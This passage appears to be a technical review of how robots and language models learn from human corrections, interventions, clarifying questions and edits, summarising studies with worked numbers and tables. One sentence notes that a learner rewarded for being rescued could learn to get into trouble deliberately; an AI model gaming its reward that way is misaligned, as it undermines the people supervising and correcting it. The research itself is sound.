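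The comparison works only if every list of weights has the same length (the square root of the sum of the squared weights), so Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues scale every list to length 1. The Boltzmann formula's predictions depend only on the product of β and the weights. Without the scaling, the robot could raise β just by shrinking the weights, and a threshold on β would be meaningless.

### An unexplained push in numbers

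Suppose a robot considers two objectives equally likely, and the person can either push it or leave it alone. Pushing earns 0.5 units less reward than leaving it alone under the first objective and 0.3 less under the second, so neither gives the person a reason to push. If the robot fixes β at 5, a push still raises its belief in the second objective from 50% to 71%, even though at that β a person with that objective would push less than one time in five.

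Now suppose the robot considers β = 0.1 and β = 5 equally likely at first.

| Combination | Chance of the push | Belief after the push |
|---|---|---|
| First objective, β = 5 | 7.6% | 6.1% |
| Second objective, β = 5 | 18.2% | 14.7% |
| First objective, β = 0.1 | 48.8% | 39.4% |
| Second objective, β = 0.1 | 49.3% | 39.8% |

The probability of the second objective rises only to 54.5%, while the probability of the low β is 79%. The low β is also the more likely value under each objective separately, so the robot would flag the push.

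The gap between the two robots' beliefs widens if the person repeats the push. After three identical pushes, the robot with a fixed β assigns a probability of 93% to the second objective. The other robot's probability for that objective has moved back to 52%, and it assigns 97% to the low β.

This caution also slows learning when a push does make sense. After a push that gains 0.5 units under the second objective and loses 0.5 under the first, the robot with a fixed β assigns 92% probability to the second objective, while the one that infers β assigns it only 72%. The person may have to push the robot that infers β again to get the same effect.

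### Estimating β while someone is pushing

The full calculation is practical when the robot doesn't have to respond immediately. For recorded demonstrations, the researchers compared 19 lists of weights and nine values of β, using 1,500 sample paths to approximate everything the person could have done. This calculation is too slow to run while someone is pushing the robot, so for corrections they split the problem into three steps.

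The first step estimates β from wasted effort. It assumes that the person decides what feature values the path should have and then looks for a push that achieves them. The robot works out the smallest push that would have changed its features by the same amount, and compares it with the real one:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

Here u is the actual push, u\* is the smallest push that would have been enough, k is the number of joints the push acts on, and λ is the penalty on effort. With seven joints and λ = 1, a push of squared size 10 gets an estimate of 3.5 if a push of squared size 9 would have been enough, and 0.44 if a push of squared size 2 would have been enough. Swinging an arm away from a laptop gets a low estimate as a way to lower a mug, because a light press downwards would have lowered it.

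The second step turns this estimate into a probability that the robot's features explain the push. To do this, the robot needs recordings of pushes whose purpose the researchers know, which show what estimates are typical when its features explain a push and when they don't.

In the third step, the robot updates its weights by the all-at-once rule, scaled down by that probability:

new θ = old θ + α · w · ΔΦ

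The number w is the probability that the features explain the push, given β̂ and the changes in the features. If α is 0.5 and the push raises closeness to the table by 0.12, the ordinary rule adds 0.06 to the weight on closeness. If w is 0.1, the robot adds 0.006 instead.

Because people often change more than one feature by accident, the researchers estimate β separately for each feature. In principle, a robot could then learn about height from a push while discounting the tilt that came with it. But the method depends on its calibration recordings, and the researchers had to tune some settings by hand. If they assumed far too much or far too little random variation in unexplained pushes, the robot would again learn from everything.

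### Recorded pushes and live ones

To get those recordings, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues asked 12 people to correct a seven-jointed robot arm as it carried a cup. Each person aimed to change the cup's distance from the table, its distance from their body, or its angle, and pushed once per run. The robot did not learn during this stage. The researchers later calculated what β̂ would have been if the robot's model had included only some of the features, so the same push could count as explained in one calculation and unexplained in another.

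The estimates were close to zero for unexplained pushes and significantly higher for explained ones (p = 0.0017). The estimates for explained pushes varied widely because some people corrected the arm more efficiently than others. Unexplained pushes also noticeably changed the features the robot knew about, so a robot with a fixed β would have learned something false from them.

Another 12 people then corrected the arm while it was learning. None had used this robot before, and ten had technical backgrounds. The arm carried the cup too high in two tasks and held it at the wrong angle in two others. In one task of each pair, the robot lacked the feature the person needed to correct. Participants saw the faulty path and the desired one, practised once, and then did two recorded rounds with each learning method, without knowing how either worked.

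| Measure | Robot has the feature | Robot lacks the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between actual and desired feature values | No clear difference (p = 0.999) | Smaller when β is inferred (p = 0.001) |
| Total distance the weights moved during learning | No clear difference (p = 0.16) | Shorter when β is inferred (p = 0.0025) |

In the survey, participants reported less unintended learning when the robot inferred β (p = 0.0046), on items such as having to undo their own corrections. They did not report that it understood them better (p = 0.46) or did the task better (p = 0.35). This is to be expected, since inferring β keeps the robot from learning the wrong lesson without teaching it the right one. The study found no clear difference on ordinary corrections, but with only 12 participants it could have missed a small loss from the robot's added caution.

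### When a missing feature passes for slight noise

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues think the method's biggest weakness is that a robot with a rich set of objectives can explain almost any push. Suppose the robot had 20 features instead of two, and one was the mug's distance from the window. Pushing the mug away from the laptop might then be an efficient way to bring it closer to the window. The robot would infer a high β, attribute any mismatch to slight noise, and conclude that the person likes mugs near windows.

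Only varied evidence can expose this mistake. If the laptop moves to the other side of the table, the person will push the mug away from the window, and no single objective that the robot can represent will fit both pushes well. Each push can be explained on its own, though, so the robot may act on the wrong objective for some time before it detects the contradiction.

The same confusion arose in an experiment with only three features. Twelve people guided the arm from a shelf to a table while keeping the cup away from their bodies. The robot had no feature for the cup's distance from a person's body. From one starting position, it rightly had low confidence in every objective. From another, some people's paths also happened to stay clear of a laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they were avoiding the laptop.

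The opposite error also occurs, because the method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people behave. When the researchers asked people to keep the cup close to the table, the robot had the right feature. But the best path according to that feature descended to the table immediately, while most people lowered the cup gradually. A single demonstration therefore looked noisy, and the robot identified the objective clearly only after combining all 12 demonstrations.

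A slip of the hand can also produce a low β. The flag therefore signals that something is wrong with the robot's explanation, but the robot needs other evidence to tell a missing feature from an accident.

### Ignoring the push or showing what it taught

The simplest response is to discard the correction. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues suggest doing this when the robot is working on its own task near a person, and stopping to ask when the robot and the person share a task. Discarding works well for accidental corrections and takes none of the person's time. It works poorly in the laptop example, because the robot never improves and the person has to push the arm aside on every trip.

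Alternatively, the robot could learn from the push provisionally, show the person how it now plans to move, and let them undo the update. This would work only if people can tell from the robot's motion what it has misunderstood. *Robots That Know What to Ask* gives some reason to doubt that they can. It describes demonstrations in which the cup's distance from a laptop varies a lot, either because the person doesn't care about the distance (the model's weight on that feature is near zero) or because they were busy keeping the cup upright (the person's β for that feature is near zero). The demonstrations look the same in both cases.

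Twelve people gave a real robot arm new demonstrations under three conditions. In one the robot only asked for more, in another it first showed them what it had learned, and in the third it named the feature it was unsure about. The researchers measured how much the new demonstrations improved the learned objective, on a scale where 1 is the full range of possible reward.

| What the robot did before asking | Change in reward |
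|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.018 |
| Performed the task as it had learned it | −0.016 |
| Named the uncertain feature | +0.021 |

Watching the robot helped no more than getting no guidance, but having the robot name the feature helped significantly (p < 0.001 against either alternative). The changes are small, and part of the gain may come from the learning rule, which gave extra weight to the new demonstrations where they concerned the named feature. The robot also always named the correct feature, which a robot that has no feature for the laptop cannot do.

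### Teaching the robot a new feature

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), a low β means the robot cannot explain a push and needs to learn a feature. The robot then stops and asks the person for *feature traces*. In the laptop example, the person places the arm directly above the laptop and moves the arm away until the distance feels comfortable, then repeats this in other directions and from other heights. The feature's value should be highest at the start of each trace and fall steadily to the end.

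A small neural network learns the feature from comparisons between points on the same trace. It should give the earlier point in each pair a higher value, though a Boltzmann formula allows for occasional exceptions. One trace of 39 points yields 741 pairs, so ten traces yield 7,410. Extra comparisons train the network to give all the starting points about the same value, and to do the same for all the end points.

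The robot then adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero and returns to the push it couldn't explain. It updates only the weight of the feature that changed most, which should now be distance from the laptop, so the person doesn't have to repeat the correction.

Traces are useful because they separate what matters from how much it matters, whereas a demonstration of the whole task mixes the two. In tests with expert data, the robot learned objectives closer to the true ones in all three tasks than a method using the same number of full demonstrations did, even though the demonstrations contained more data points.

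The network can also pick up incidental patterns of its own. Its raw input was 27 numbers giving the positions of the arm's joints and the objects, and the orientation of the hand. Some of these change together as the arm moves, and the researchers found it so hard to train on positions and orientations at once that they reported results for one or the other.

Twelve people new to the method then taught three features to a robot arm by dragging it with a cursor. The arm was simulated because the pandemic ruled out using the real one. Their features were far more accurate than untrained networks (p < 0.0001) and not significantly worse than an expert's (p = 0.096). When the participants saw pictures of what the robot had learned, they became more confident that they had taught it well. Most of them had taught it well, so the study doesn't show whether such pictures would help someone notice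 a bad feature.

The researchers had told participants which features to teach. They argue that someone who has just corrected a robot should know what they were trying to correct. This is plausible for a laptop, but they acknowledge that a person might not know how to demonstrate something as abstract as comfort. The argument also fails for slips, because a robot that asks for a demonstration after every low β would sometimes ask when the person had only twitched. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) avoids this trigger in a second version of the method, where people teach every feature before showing how to combine them.

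Instead of providing traces, a person can say what is wrong. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, a language model edits the feature list. It first checks whether the existing features cover the person's remark, which serves the same purpose as the low β. If they don't, it writes the code to compute a new one. In simulated sequences of five corrections, the robot usually behaved as the person wanted after one or two. But the method cannot use a push without a remark, and it uses remarks only to choose features, so "stay even further away from the laptop" would not raise the weight on a feature the robot already has.

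### When a question is worth the interruption

Before asking for ten traces, the robot could ask whether the person meant to avoid the laptop. *Value of Information* (2026) sets out the standard rule for such decisions:

net value of a question = expected value of acting after the answer − value of acting now − cost of asking

The agent asks the question with the highest net value, and acts as soon as no question has a positive one.

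Suppose a robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the push was about the laptop and a 40% chance that it was a slip. Going straight over the laptop is worth 0 if the push was about the laptop and 10 if it was a slip. Going around is worth 10 if the push was about the laptop and 8 if it was a slip, because it takes longer. Without asking, the robot should go around, which has an expected value of 9.2. With an answer it could always get 10, so the answer is worth 0.8, and the robot should not ask if asking loses 1. If the detour were slow enough to be worth only 5 after a slip, the answer would be worth 2, and the robot should ask. The robot is equally unsure about the push with either detour, so a robot that asks whenever its uncertainty is high will ask too often.

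The calculation works only if the laptop is among the robot's candidate explanations, and under misspecification it isn't. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by having a language model propose, in words, what the user might want. The model then simulates the user's answer to each possible question and estimates how much better the assistant would do with that answer.

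They tested the method on planning household cooking for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, the method satisfied 56% to 59% of the hidden ones. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Even an assistant that always asked did about six points worse than the method.

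An AI system can sometimes skip a question if the user can correct it afterwards. In a second task, the researchers had systems answer ambiguous queries and let simulated users correct wrong answers. With a small language model, theirs was the only method that then needed fewer questions and corrections in total, because it often answered first and waited to see if the user objected. This suggests that a robot should act on its best guess when the person can easily push it again, and ask first when a mistake could ruin a laptop. But the simulated users stated their corrections in words, and waiting for a correction is less useful if it will be another push that the robot can't explain.

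Timing also matters. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed a piece of information from the instructions for 84 computer tasks and supplied it to AI agents at different points during the work, in more than 6,000 runs. The table shows the proportion of tasks in one of their three sets that an agent completed at least once in three tries.

| When the agent got the information | Missing goal | Missing input, such as a data source |
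|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

An agent that learned the goal 30% of the way through a task got only about a quarter of the benefit of learning it at 10%. Getting information about inputs very late was worse than never getting it. When three models from late 2025 could choose whether and when to ask, one asked in 52% of sessions and another in 23%, but on average they first asked around halfway through. The third never asked. A question about a push is usually about the goal, so these results suggest asking at once, because after the mug has passed the laptop, the answer can only help on later trips.

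One person may also supervise several agents. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model this with separate penalties for interrupting the person, taking up their time with answering, and delaying each task. They prove that no ranking of questions based on each agent's situation alone is always best, because answering one agent keeps the others waiting. They also find that an agent with other work to do can benefit from asking sooner, since the person can answer while it carries on. A robot could likewise ask about the laptop while still lifting the mug from the shelf. Across 864 simulated cases, a policy that accounts for how pairs of tasks delay each other had an average penalty 18% to 31% lower than three common rules for when to ask.

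These three studies of asking people about their corrections used simulated users, supplied the correct information directly, or assumed that every answer is right. Real people are less reliable when asked about their own corrections. Someone who tilted a mug by turning their wrist out of habit may not know they tilted it, and if the robot asks whether they wanted it tilted, they may say yes just to get on with the task.

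## When people step in and when they let errors pass

A person's decision to step in and correct a robot is evidence separate from the correction. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a mug across a table and a person pushes the arm down and to one side. If they push just as the mug nears a laptop, they are probably protecting the laptop. If they make the same push as soon as the arm lifts the mug, they probably think the mug is too high. The learner can also interpret a person's choice to watch the whole trip without touching the arm.

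*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) separates two ways of using an intervention. The learner can take the fact that someone stepped in as a sign that the preceding behaviour was poor, or it can learn from the corrected path. Learners that use the decision usually make three assumptions:

- People step in only when the system is going wrong.
- They can tell accurately whether it is.
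- If they do nothing, they approve.

### Supervising a good robot and a bad one

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, tested these assumptions on 60 people. Each person watched a robot arm try to place 64 coloured shapes into holes of matching colours, and could take hold of the arm at any time to redirect it. If left alone, the robot would have succeeded in 75% of trials for half the participants and in 25% for the other half. Half of the planned failures headed for a hole of the wrong colour, and the rest missed the holes.

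The researchers also varied how clearly the motion revealed the robot's goal. The arm took an efficient path, exaggerated its direction to reveal the goal early, or first moved towards holes other than its goal. Ten people saw each combination of competence and clarity. The robot followed fixed paths and everyone received the maximum pay, but participants believed that the robot was learning from them and that their pay depended on its success.

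| | Competent robot | Incompetent robot | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would-be successes that people corrected | 9.8% | 2.0% | 0.017 |
| Would-be failures that people left alone | 2.8% | 11.3% | < 0.0001 |

The clarity of the motion had no significant effect on either rate. People also stepped in earlier with the competent robot, provided its motion wasn't misleading. They typically stepped in with 14% to 16% of its path remaining, compared with 4% to 5% for the incompetent robot.

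Wang and colleagues had expected the opposite, thinking people would trust a competent robot and wait. They now suggest that people expect a lot of a competent robot and step in at the first sign of trouble, but give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt until it is clearly about to fail. The study did not test this explanation directly. Tiredness could also explain the result, since the incompetent robot needed three times as many corrections, but participants missed more errors in the first half of the session than in the second.

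The two rates for missed corrections may be swapped. The 30 people with the incompetent robot saw a total of 1,440 would-be failures. If they had missed 11.3% of these, they would have made about 1,290 corrections, including the few unneeded ones. The paper reports 1,411, which is almost exactly what a miss rate of 2.8% would give. Swapping the rates also brings the expected total for the competent robot closer to the reported count. If the labels are reversed, people missed more of the competent robot's errors, as the researchers first predicted. High expectations would then explain the unneeded corrections and the earlier timing, but not the missed errors.

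### Which mistake does more harm

Wang and colleagues argue that missed corrections do more harm than unneeded ones. Someone who needlessly guides a red shape to the red hole still shows the robot where red shapes go, but a missed correction can teach the robot that a failure was a success. They therefore advise designers to reduce missed corrections, even if people then make more unneeded ones. Whether this is good advice depends on what information the learner uses.

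| What the learner uses | Unneeded correction | Missed correction |
|---|---|---|
| Where the correction ends | Adds a valid example | Loses an example |
| The fact that someone stepped in | Penalises good behaviour | Leaves bad behaviour unpenalised |
| The difference between the two paths | Teaches incidental differences | Loses a lesson |
| Silence as approval | Withholds approval from a success | Records a failure as a success |

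The argument works for a learner that uses the end of the correction. It is weaker for one that compares the original path with the corrected one, as most of the methods in earlier sections do. If both paths would have put the shape in the right hole, they differ only in things like the route and the angle of the wrist. If the person didn't care about any of these, the learner learns something the person didn't intend.

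It is also weaker for a learner that treats stepping in as proof of a mistake. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the action just before each intervention a reward of −1 and every other action 0. The robot then learns by trial and error to avoid interventions. The method suits people who can spot a mistake but can't fix it well. For example, a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision has shown that something went wrong earlier, but the car shouldn't learn to slam on the brakes. In simulations, the method did two to three times as well on average as the best methods that copied people's corrections. It relies on people being more likely to step in when the robot's action is worse.

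At the rates in the first table, a competent robot would receive an average penalty of 0.10 on paths that would have succeeded and 0.97 on paths that would have failed. If the unneeded corrections fell on successful paths at random, the robot could still tell good paths from bad. But people step in when a path looks wrong to them, so these corrections would tend to fall on successful paths that look odd, and the robot would learn to avoid those paths.

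This problem can grow as a robot improves, because people have more successes to interrupt and fewer failures to correct. The same rates imply that roughly a quarter of all corrections to the competent robot were unneeded, compared with fewer than 1% for the incompetent one. These figures pool all participants, who varied a great deal, and when Wang and colleagues calculated the share of unneeded corrections for each person, they found no significant difference between the robots.

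Results have been less encouraging with real people than with simulated ones. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had four people supervise simulated robot arms on two tasks, and the method from *RLIF* failed to learn either task within the 8,000 or 12,000 steps allowed. Unneeded corrections may not be the main reason it failed, because a method that learned from task rewards instead of penalties for interventions also failed.

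### Treating silence as approval

People usually let the robot carry on, so a learner that uses only their interventions discards most of its data. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) proposed using the periods without intervention as well. The fuller account, *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021), assumes that a person tolerates any behaviour that is good enough and takes over as soon as it isn't.

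Their method sorts each run into three groups of actions and learns a cost for every action in every situation:

1. The robot's actions well before a takeover count as good enough, so their cost must be below a threshold.
2. Its last few actions before the takeover count as bad, so their cost must be above the threshold.
3. The person's own actions must cost less than the alternatives available at the time.

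The robot then chooses the action with the lowest cost. The threshold lets the robot act differently from the person, as long as the person wouldn't feel the need to step in.

The first two rules address a weakness of copying only the corrections. Suppose a car keeps drifting towards a wall and the driver steers it back each time. A car that copies only the driver's actions can learn to recover perfectly without learning to stay away from the wall. Spencer and colleagues construct a simple example in which such a learner copies the person without error but still needs rescuing on every run.

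The method was tested on a one-tenth-scale model car that had to take a sharp right turn. The last 15 steps before each takeover, about three metres of driving, were marked as bad.

| Method | Steps driven by the person before the car stopped crashing | Total steps | Jerkiness of final steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying complete demonstrations | Still crashing after 1,680 | Still crashing after 1,680 | 0.0090 |
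| Copying only the corrections | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| Also using silence and the timing of takeovers | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 |

On the real car, learning from periods when the human made no correction made the steering smoother but did not speed up learning. A car that learned only from corrections saw mostly sharp recovery manoeuvres, and it wove from side to side. In simulation, the method that used the periods without corrections also learned fastest.

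The person in the real test had been trained to step in consistently. When the researchers replaced the human with a simulated expert that scored similar-looking situations very differently, the learner's performance stopped improving early. They also varied how readily a simulated expert took over. An expert that stepped in too readily did more of the driving and kept the car from making mistakes it could learn from, while one that almost never stepped in taught it very little.

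Silence is also weaker evidence of success when the robot is bad at its task, because more of its attempts are failures. Based on the published rates in the study of coloured shapes, about 26% of the trials that people left alone would have been failures for the incompetent robot, compared with about 1% for the competent one. If the two miss rates are swapped, the incompetent robot's figure is still higher, at 8% compared with 4%.

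Wang and colleagues advise the opposite, being more wary of silence when the robot is competent. They report that the competent robot would have failed in 7.1% of uncorrected trials and the incompetent one in 4.1%. Those figures don't fit the published miss rates. If the miss rates are reversed, the figures fit them better with their own labels reversed too. The difference also disappeared when they left out each person's first eight trials, so it is a poor basis for a general rule.

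### When stepping in takes effort

People may also keep quiet because an error isn't worth the trouble of fixing. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, build this into a model of when people intervene:

P(step in) = F(V(own action) − V(expected robot action) − c)

V is how good an action is, including its later consequences, and c is the effort of stepping in. F uses a bell curve to turn the result into a probability, so F(0) is 50%, F(1) is 84% and F(−1) is 16%. The person has to decide whether to step in before seeing what the robot does next, so the formula uses the action they expect. If they step in, they choose what to do according to the Boltzmann model.

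In this model, the meaning of silence depends on how much effort it takes to step in. Suppose a learner is used to infer whether a person expects the robot's next action to be 2 units worse than their own or just as good.

| Effort c | Evidence from silence that the action is just as good | Evidence from stepping in that it is worse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 to 1 | 5.3 to 1 |
| 3 | 1.2 to 1 | 118 to 1 |

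When stepping in is hard, an intervention is strong evidence that the person saw a serious problem, but we can infer almost nothing if they don't intervene. The same reasoning applies to text that an editor leaves unchanged.

The robot doesn't know what the person would do or what the person expects it to do, so Korkmaz and Bıyık train one neural network to predict each. The robot also uses the first network to choose its own actions. Both networks learn from every moment of a run, including those when the person did nothing.

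On four simulated tasks, this method matched or beat the best of five alternatives after training on 15 runs. But the test favoured the method, because the simulated people stepped in according to the formula the learner assumed. The method also worked with a real person and a real robot arm pushing an eight-sided block through a tight hole. The arm succeeded 80% of the time after four rounds of three runs each, while methods that mainly copied actions barely improved.

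Ten other people then supervised the same task, taking control 30% to 40% of the time. The formula predicted their interventions better than either a neural network trained on earlier rounds or a rule that always predicted no intervention. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that the formula simplifies by considering only the current moment and by assuming that people know what to expect from the robot.

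In the study of coloured shapes, unneeded corrections were less common with an incompetent robot. This is a further difficulty for the formula, which implies that they should be more common, because a person who expects poor actions should step in more readily. The formula could fit this result if c rises when a robot needs constant correction, but Korkmaz and Bıyık set c by hand for each task and keep it fixed.

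Effort also affects how learners interpret the correction itself. Many models, including the one by Losey and colleagues, assume that people accept less precision to save effort. Wang and colleagues checked this by measuring the force people applied to the arm over time and how close the gripper was to its correct position and angle when they let go. Effort and precision were positively correlated in all six groups, but the correlations ranged from 0.01 to 0.18. The strongest accounts for only about 3% of the variation, and only two are clearly different from zero.

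The researchers regard this as support for the trade-off, but the support is weak because a small correlation doesn't show that people chose to be less precise to save effort. They also treated the corrections as independent, although each person made many. A learner therefore has little reason to assume that a harder push is a more careful one.

### What makes people step in

Knowing what prompted a correction would give a learner a better idea of which changes the person intended. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) reports that people tend to take over when a robot has trouble with a difficult stage of a task, such as lining up a part, and hand back control once the robot is past it. This differs from the simplest theory, which is that people react to a bad action as it happens.

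Teegavarapu and colleagues found a similar pattern when eight people supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks. The researchers trained a separate robot to do each task well and used its estimates to score every action and situation. The learning robot's actions scored about the same when people stepped in as when they didn't, but its progress had usually stalled or reversed before a takeover.

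They turned this into a rule that predicts an intervention when progress over the last several steps falls below a threshold, and tested the rule on held-out data.

| Prediction rule | Share of predicted interventions that were real | Share of real interventions that the rule predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of recent progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| Poor current action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Random, at people's average rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |

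Lack of progress was the best predictor of interventions, but in more than four out of five cases where it predicted one, people did not step in. The instructions may also have contributed to its ranking as the best predictor, because the researchers had asked people to step in when the robot was failing or making too little progress.

For a learner, a stall is harder to interpret than a single bad action. The last action before the intervention may have been no worse than the ten before it, so it is wrong to penalise that action alone. The person's correction may not be much better either, since in this study the person's action scored higher than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. Some of the other corrections may have been reasonable steps in a different plan, such as grasping an object from the left instead of the right, which the scoring robot did not rate higher.

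Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore use interventions as hints about what to try. Their method adds a small bonus to the actions people take while in control, and the robot learns from experience whether such actions help. The method keeps the bonus out of its estimates for earlier steps, because otherwise the robot would learn to get into trouble in order to be rescued. With this method, a two-armed robot put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of attempts, while the best rival method never succeeded. When pouring coffee beans from a test tube, the success rates were 70% and 30%, though from only ten attempts each.

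### What timing adds

In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) looked more closely at the motion that precedes a correction. They used 3,585 corrections by 120 people who had supervised the robot with the coloured shapes. For each moment of the robot's planned path, they calculated seven features, including whether the arm was heading straight for the correct hole, whether it moved as a person might expect, and whether it had just changed direction. One feature was the Boltzmann model's measure of optimality, which in this task depended on path length.

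A neural network given all seven features was better at predicting whether and when people would step in than one given only the Boltzmann feature. No single feature was responsible for most of the improvement. Removing the Boltzmann feature made predictions of later corrections worse, so people seem to respond to inefficient motion, among other things. Removing the distance to the goal made most predictions better, which suggests people pay more attention to how the arm is moving than to how far it has to go.

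This is a limited test of the Boltzmann model. The model might have predicted people's interventions better if the measure of what they wanted from the robot had included more than path length.

The researchers then asked whether timing could help a robot work out which hole the person had in mind. For each possible goal, they combined the probability of stepping in at that moment with the probability of starting the push in that way:

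P(goal | timing, start of push) ∝ P(timing | goal)^0.8 × P(start of push | goal)^0.2

The timing of a push helps identify the person's goal because each goal makes a push more likely at some moments than at others. If the arm turns away from the red hole and someone immediately grabs it, they probably want the red hole. The start of the push is where the person grabs the gripper and the speed and direction in which they first move it. The exponents were chosen because they gave the most accurate results in a trial.

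For corrections in the first 90% of the robot's path, combining their timing with the start of the push located the goal more accurately than using either alone. A robot could therefore start helping before the person has finished the correction. But many people waited until the very end, and with those corrections included, adding timing made the results worse than using the start of the push alone. By then, the person often grabbed the arm close to the correct hole, so its position already indicated the goal.

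Timing also did not improve the estimate after the correction ended, because people usually let go of the gripper very close to the right hole. A push on an arm carrying a mug is harder to interpret, since it may not be clear from the mug's final position whether the person was thinking of its height or of the laptop. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald expect timing to be more useful in complex tasks like this, but have not tested it on one.

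## Intended and incidental changes in edited text

The designers of a robot arm usually decide in advance which features can matter to the person correcting it, such as a mug's height, its tilt and its distance from a laptop. There is no equivalent list for an email. A user who edits one may care about its tone, its length, the order of its points or a single word, and the learner must infer which from only the original and edited texts.

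In *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), eight trained creative writers edited 200 paragraphs written by language models and described in their own words each problem they fixed. They used 50 descriptions for roughly 1,600 edits, and the researchers merged the descriptions into seven categories, including cliché and awkward word choice. These categories work for literary prose, since a later group of writers needed another one for only 10 of 8,035 edits, but they don't cover problems such as a greeting that is too casual for one's boss.

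Many wordings can also serve equally well. In *This translation is not too bad*, Koponen (2013) asked 11 Finnish speakers to choose among machine translations of 139 short English sentences and to edit their choice where necessary. For "This apple is not too bad", they produced ten different versions. A learner that treats one of these as the right answer may acquire a preference the editor doesn't have.

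Editors also tend to stop once a draft is good enough. In *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* (2020), people edited only 37 of 150 passages that a machine had translated from German to English, and the ones they left alone may have been merely acceptable. They also edited some human translations, without knowing which were which, so an edited passage may have had nothing wrong with it.

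Grammar can also make one edit require another. Koponen and Salmi give the example of an editor who replaces a noun and then has to change the gender of its adjective. The new adjective ending is a side effect, and the learner can work out its cause from the rules of the language. People sometimes miss these further changes. *A product and process analysis of post-editor corrections* (Koponen, Salmi and Nikulin, 2019) describes translation students who changed "you" from plural to singular in one part of a sentence and forgot to change the rest.

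### Measuring the size of an edit

*Edit cost* measures how much a person changed a text. It is usually the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions of words, or pieces of words, needed to turn the draft into the edited version. Suppose a model drafts this email: "Hi Sam! The report is done. Hope your weekend was fun. Can we meet Tuesday?" The user changes it to "Dear Dr Lee, The report is done. Can we meet Teusday?"

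| Change | Edit cost in words | Intended? |
|---|---|---|
| "Hi Sam!" becomes "Dear Dr Lee," | 3 | Yes |
| The sentence about the weekend goes | 5 | Yes |
| "Tuesday" becomes "Teusday" | 1 | No |

The total is 9, or 0.6 per word of the draft. The typo adds to the total even though it makes the email worse. The measure also doesn't weight edits by importance. Changing "Tuesday" to "Thursday" would add only 1, but leaving the wrong day could do more harm than any remark about the weekend.

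Comparing a draft with its edited version also misses work that doesn't show in the edited version. Koponen and colleagues logged the keystrokes of 33 students who edited versions of the same short text. The students took between 6 and 39 minutes and used between 113 and 3,347 keystrokes, some of them to type words they later deleted. *DivEMT* (2022) reports that translators' editing effort correlated poorly with automatic scores of translation quality, so at least one of the two is a poor guide to the draft's quality.

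### Three readings of one edited email

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, describe three ways to train a language model on an edit. The simplest is imitation, which treats the edited email as the right answer. If π(y′ | x) is the probability that the model writes the edited email y′ when given the task x, training maximises the average of:

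log π(y′ | x)

This assumes that the edited email is close to what the user originally wanted, which may not be true because people write differently when they edit a draft than when they start with a blank page. Toral (2019), in *Post-editese*, argues that a machine translation primes its editor, so the edited text keeps traces of the machine's output. A model that learns to imitate such edits is therefore partly relearning its own patterns.

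Preference training assumes only that the edited email is better than the draft y, as coactive learning does. A common version maximises the average of:

log σ(τ · log[π(y′ | x) / π₀(y′ | x)] − τ · log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)])

Here π₀ is the model before training, and σ converts any number into a probability. The number τ sets the strength of the penalty that keeps the model near its starting point. Suppose training has made the edited email 20 times more likely and the draft 20 times less likely. With τ = 0.1, the formula gives a 65% probability that the user prefers the edited email, and with τ = 1 it gives more than 99%. A model with a small τ therefore has to move further from its starting point to express the same preference.

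The remaining approach treats the edit as a cost to reduce. The learner trains a second model to predict the edit cost of any draft, then trains the first model to minimise:

predicted edit cost + τ · log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

This method uses the amount that the user changed but ignores what they wrote instead. The table applies each reading to the email.

| Part of the email | Right answer | Better than the draft | Cost to reduce |
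|---|---|---|---|
| Formal greeting | Copy it | Favour it over the casual one | Draft was 3 words off |
| Missing weekend sentence | Leave such sentences out | Favour leaving it out | Draft was 5 words off |
| Typo | Copy it | Favour the misspelling | Draft was 1 word off |
| "The report is done." | Copy it | Little effect, as both versions have it | Draft was fine here |

None of the three methods distinguishes the typo from the greeting. Random typos will mostly average out over many emails, but a habit such as replacing "utilise" will not, so all three will learn it whether or not the user cares about it.

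The three methods also treat an unedited draft differently. Imitation uses it as a perfect example, the cost method assigns it a cost of zero, and preference training can't use it because there is no second version to compare it with.

### Describing the preference in words

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, leave the model itself unchanged. Their method, CIPHER, asks a language model to describe the preference behind an edit, then reuses the description in similar situations:

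1. The user sets a task, such as writing an email from notes.
2. CIPHER finds the most similar earlier tasks and merges the preferences it stored for them into one description.
3. The assistant writes a draft with this description in its instructions.
4. The user edits the draft.
5. If the edit cost exceeds a threshold, a language model writes a new description that best explains the edit. Otherwise CIPHER keeps the description it has just used.
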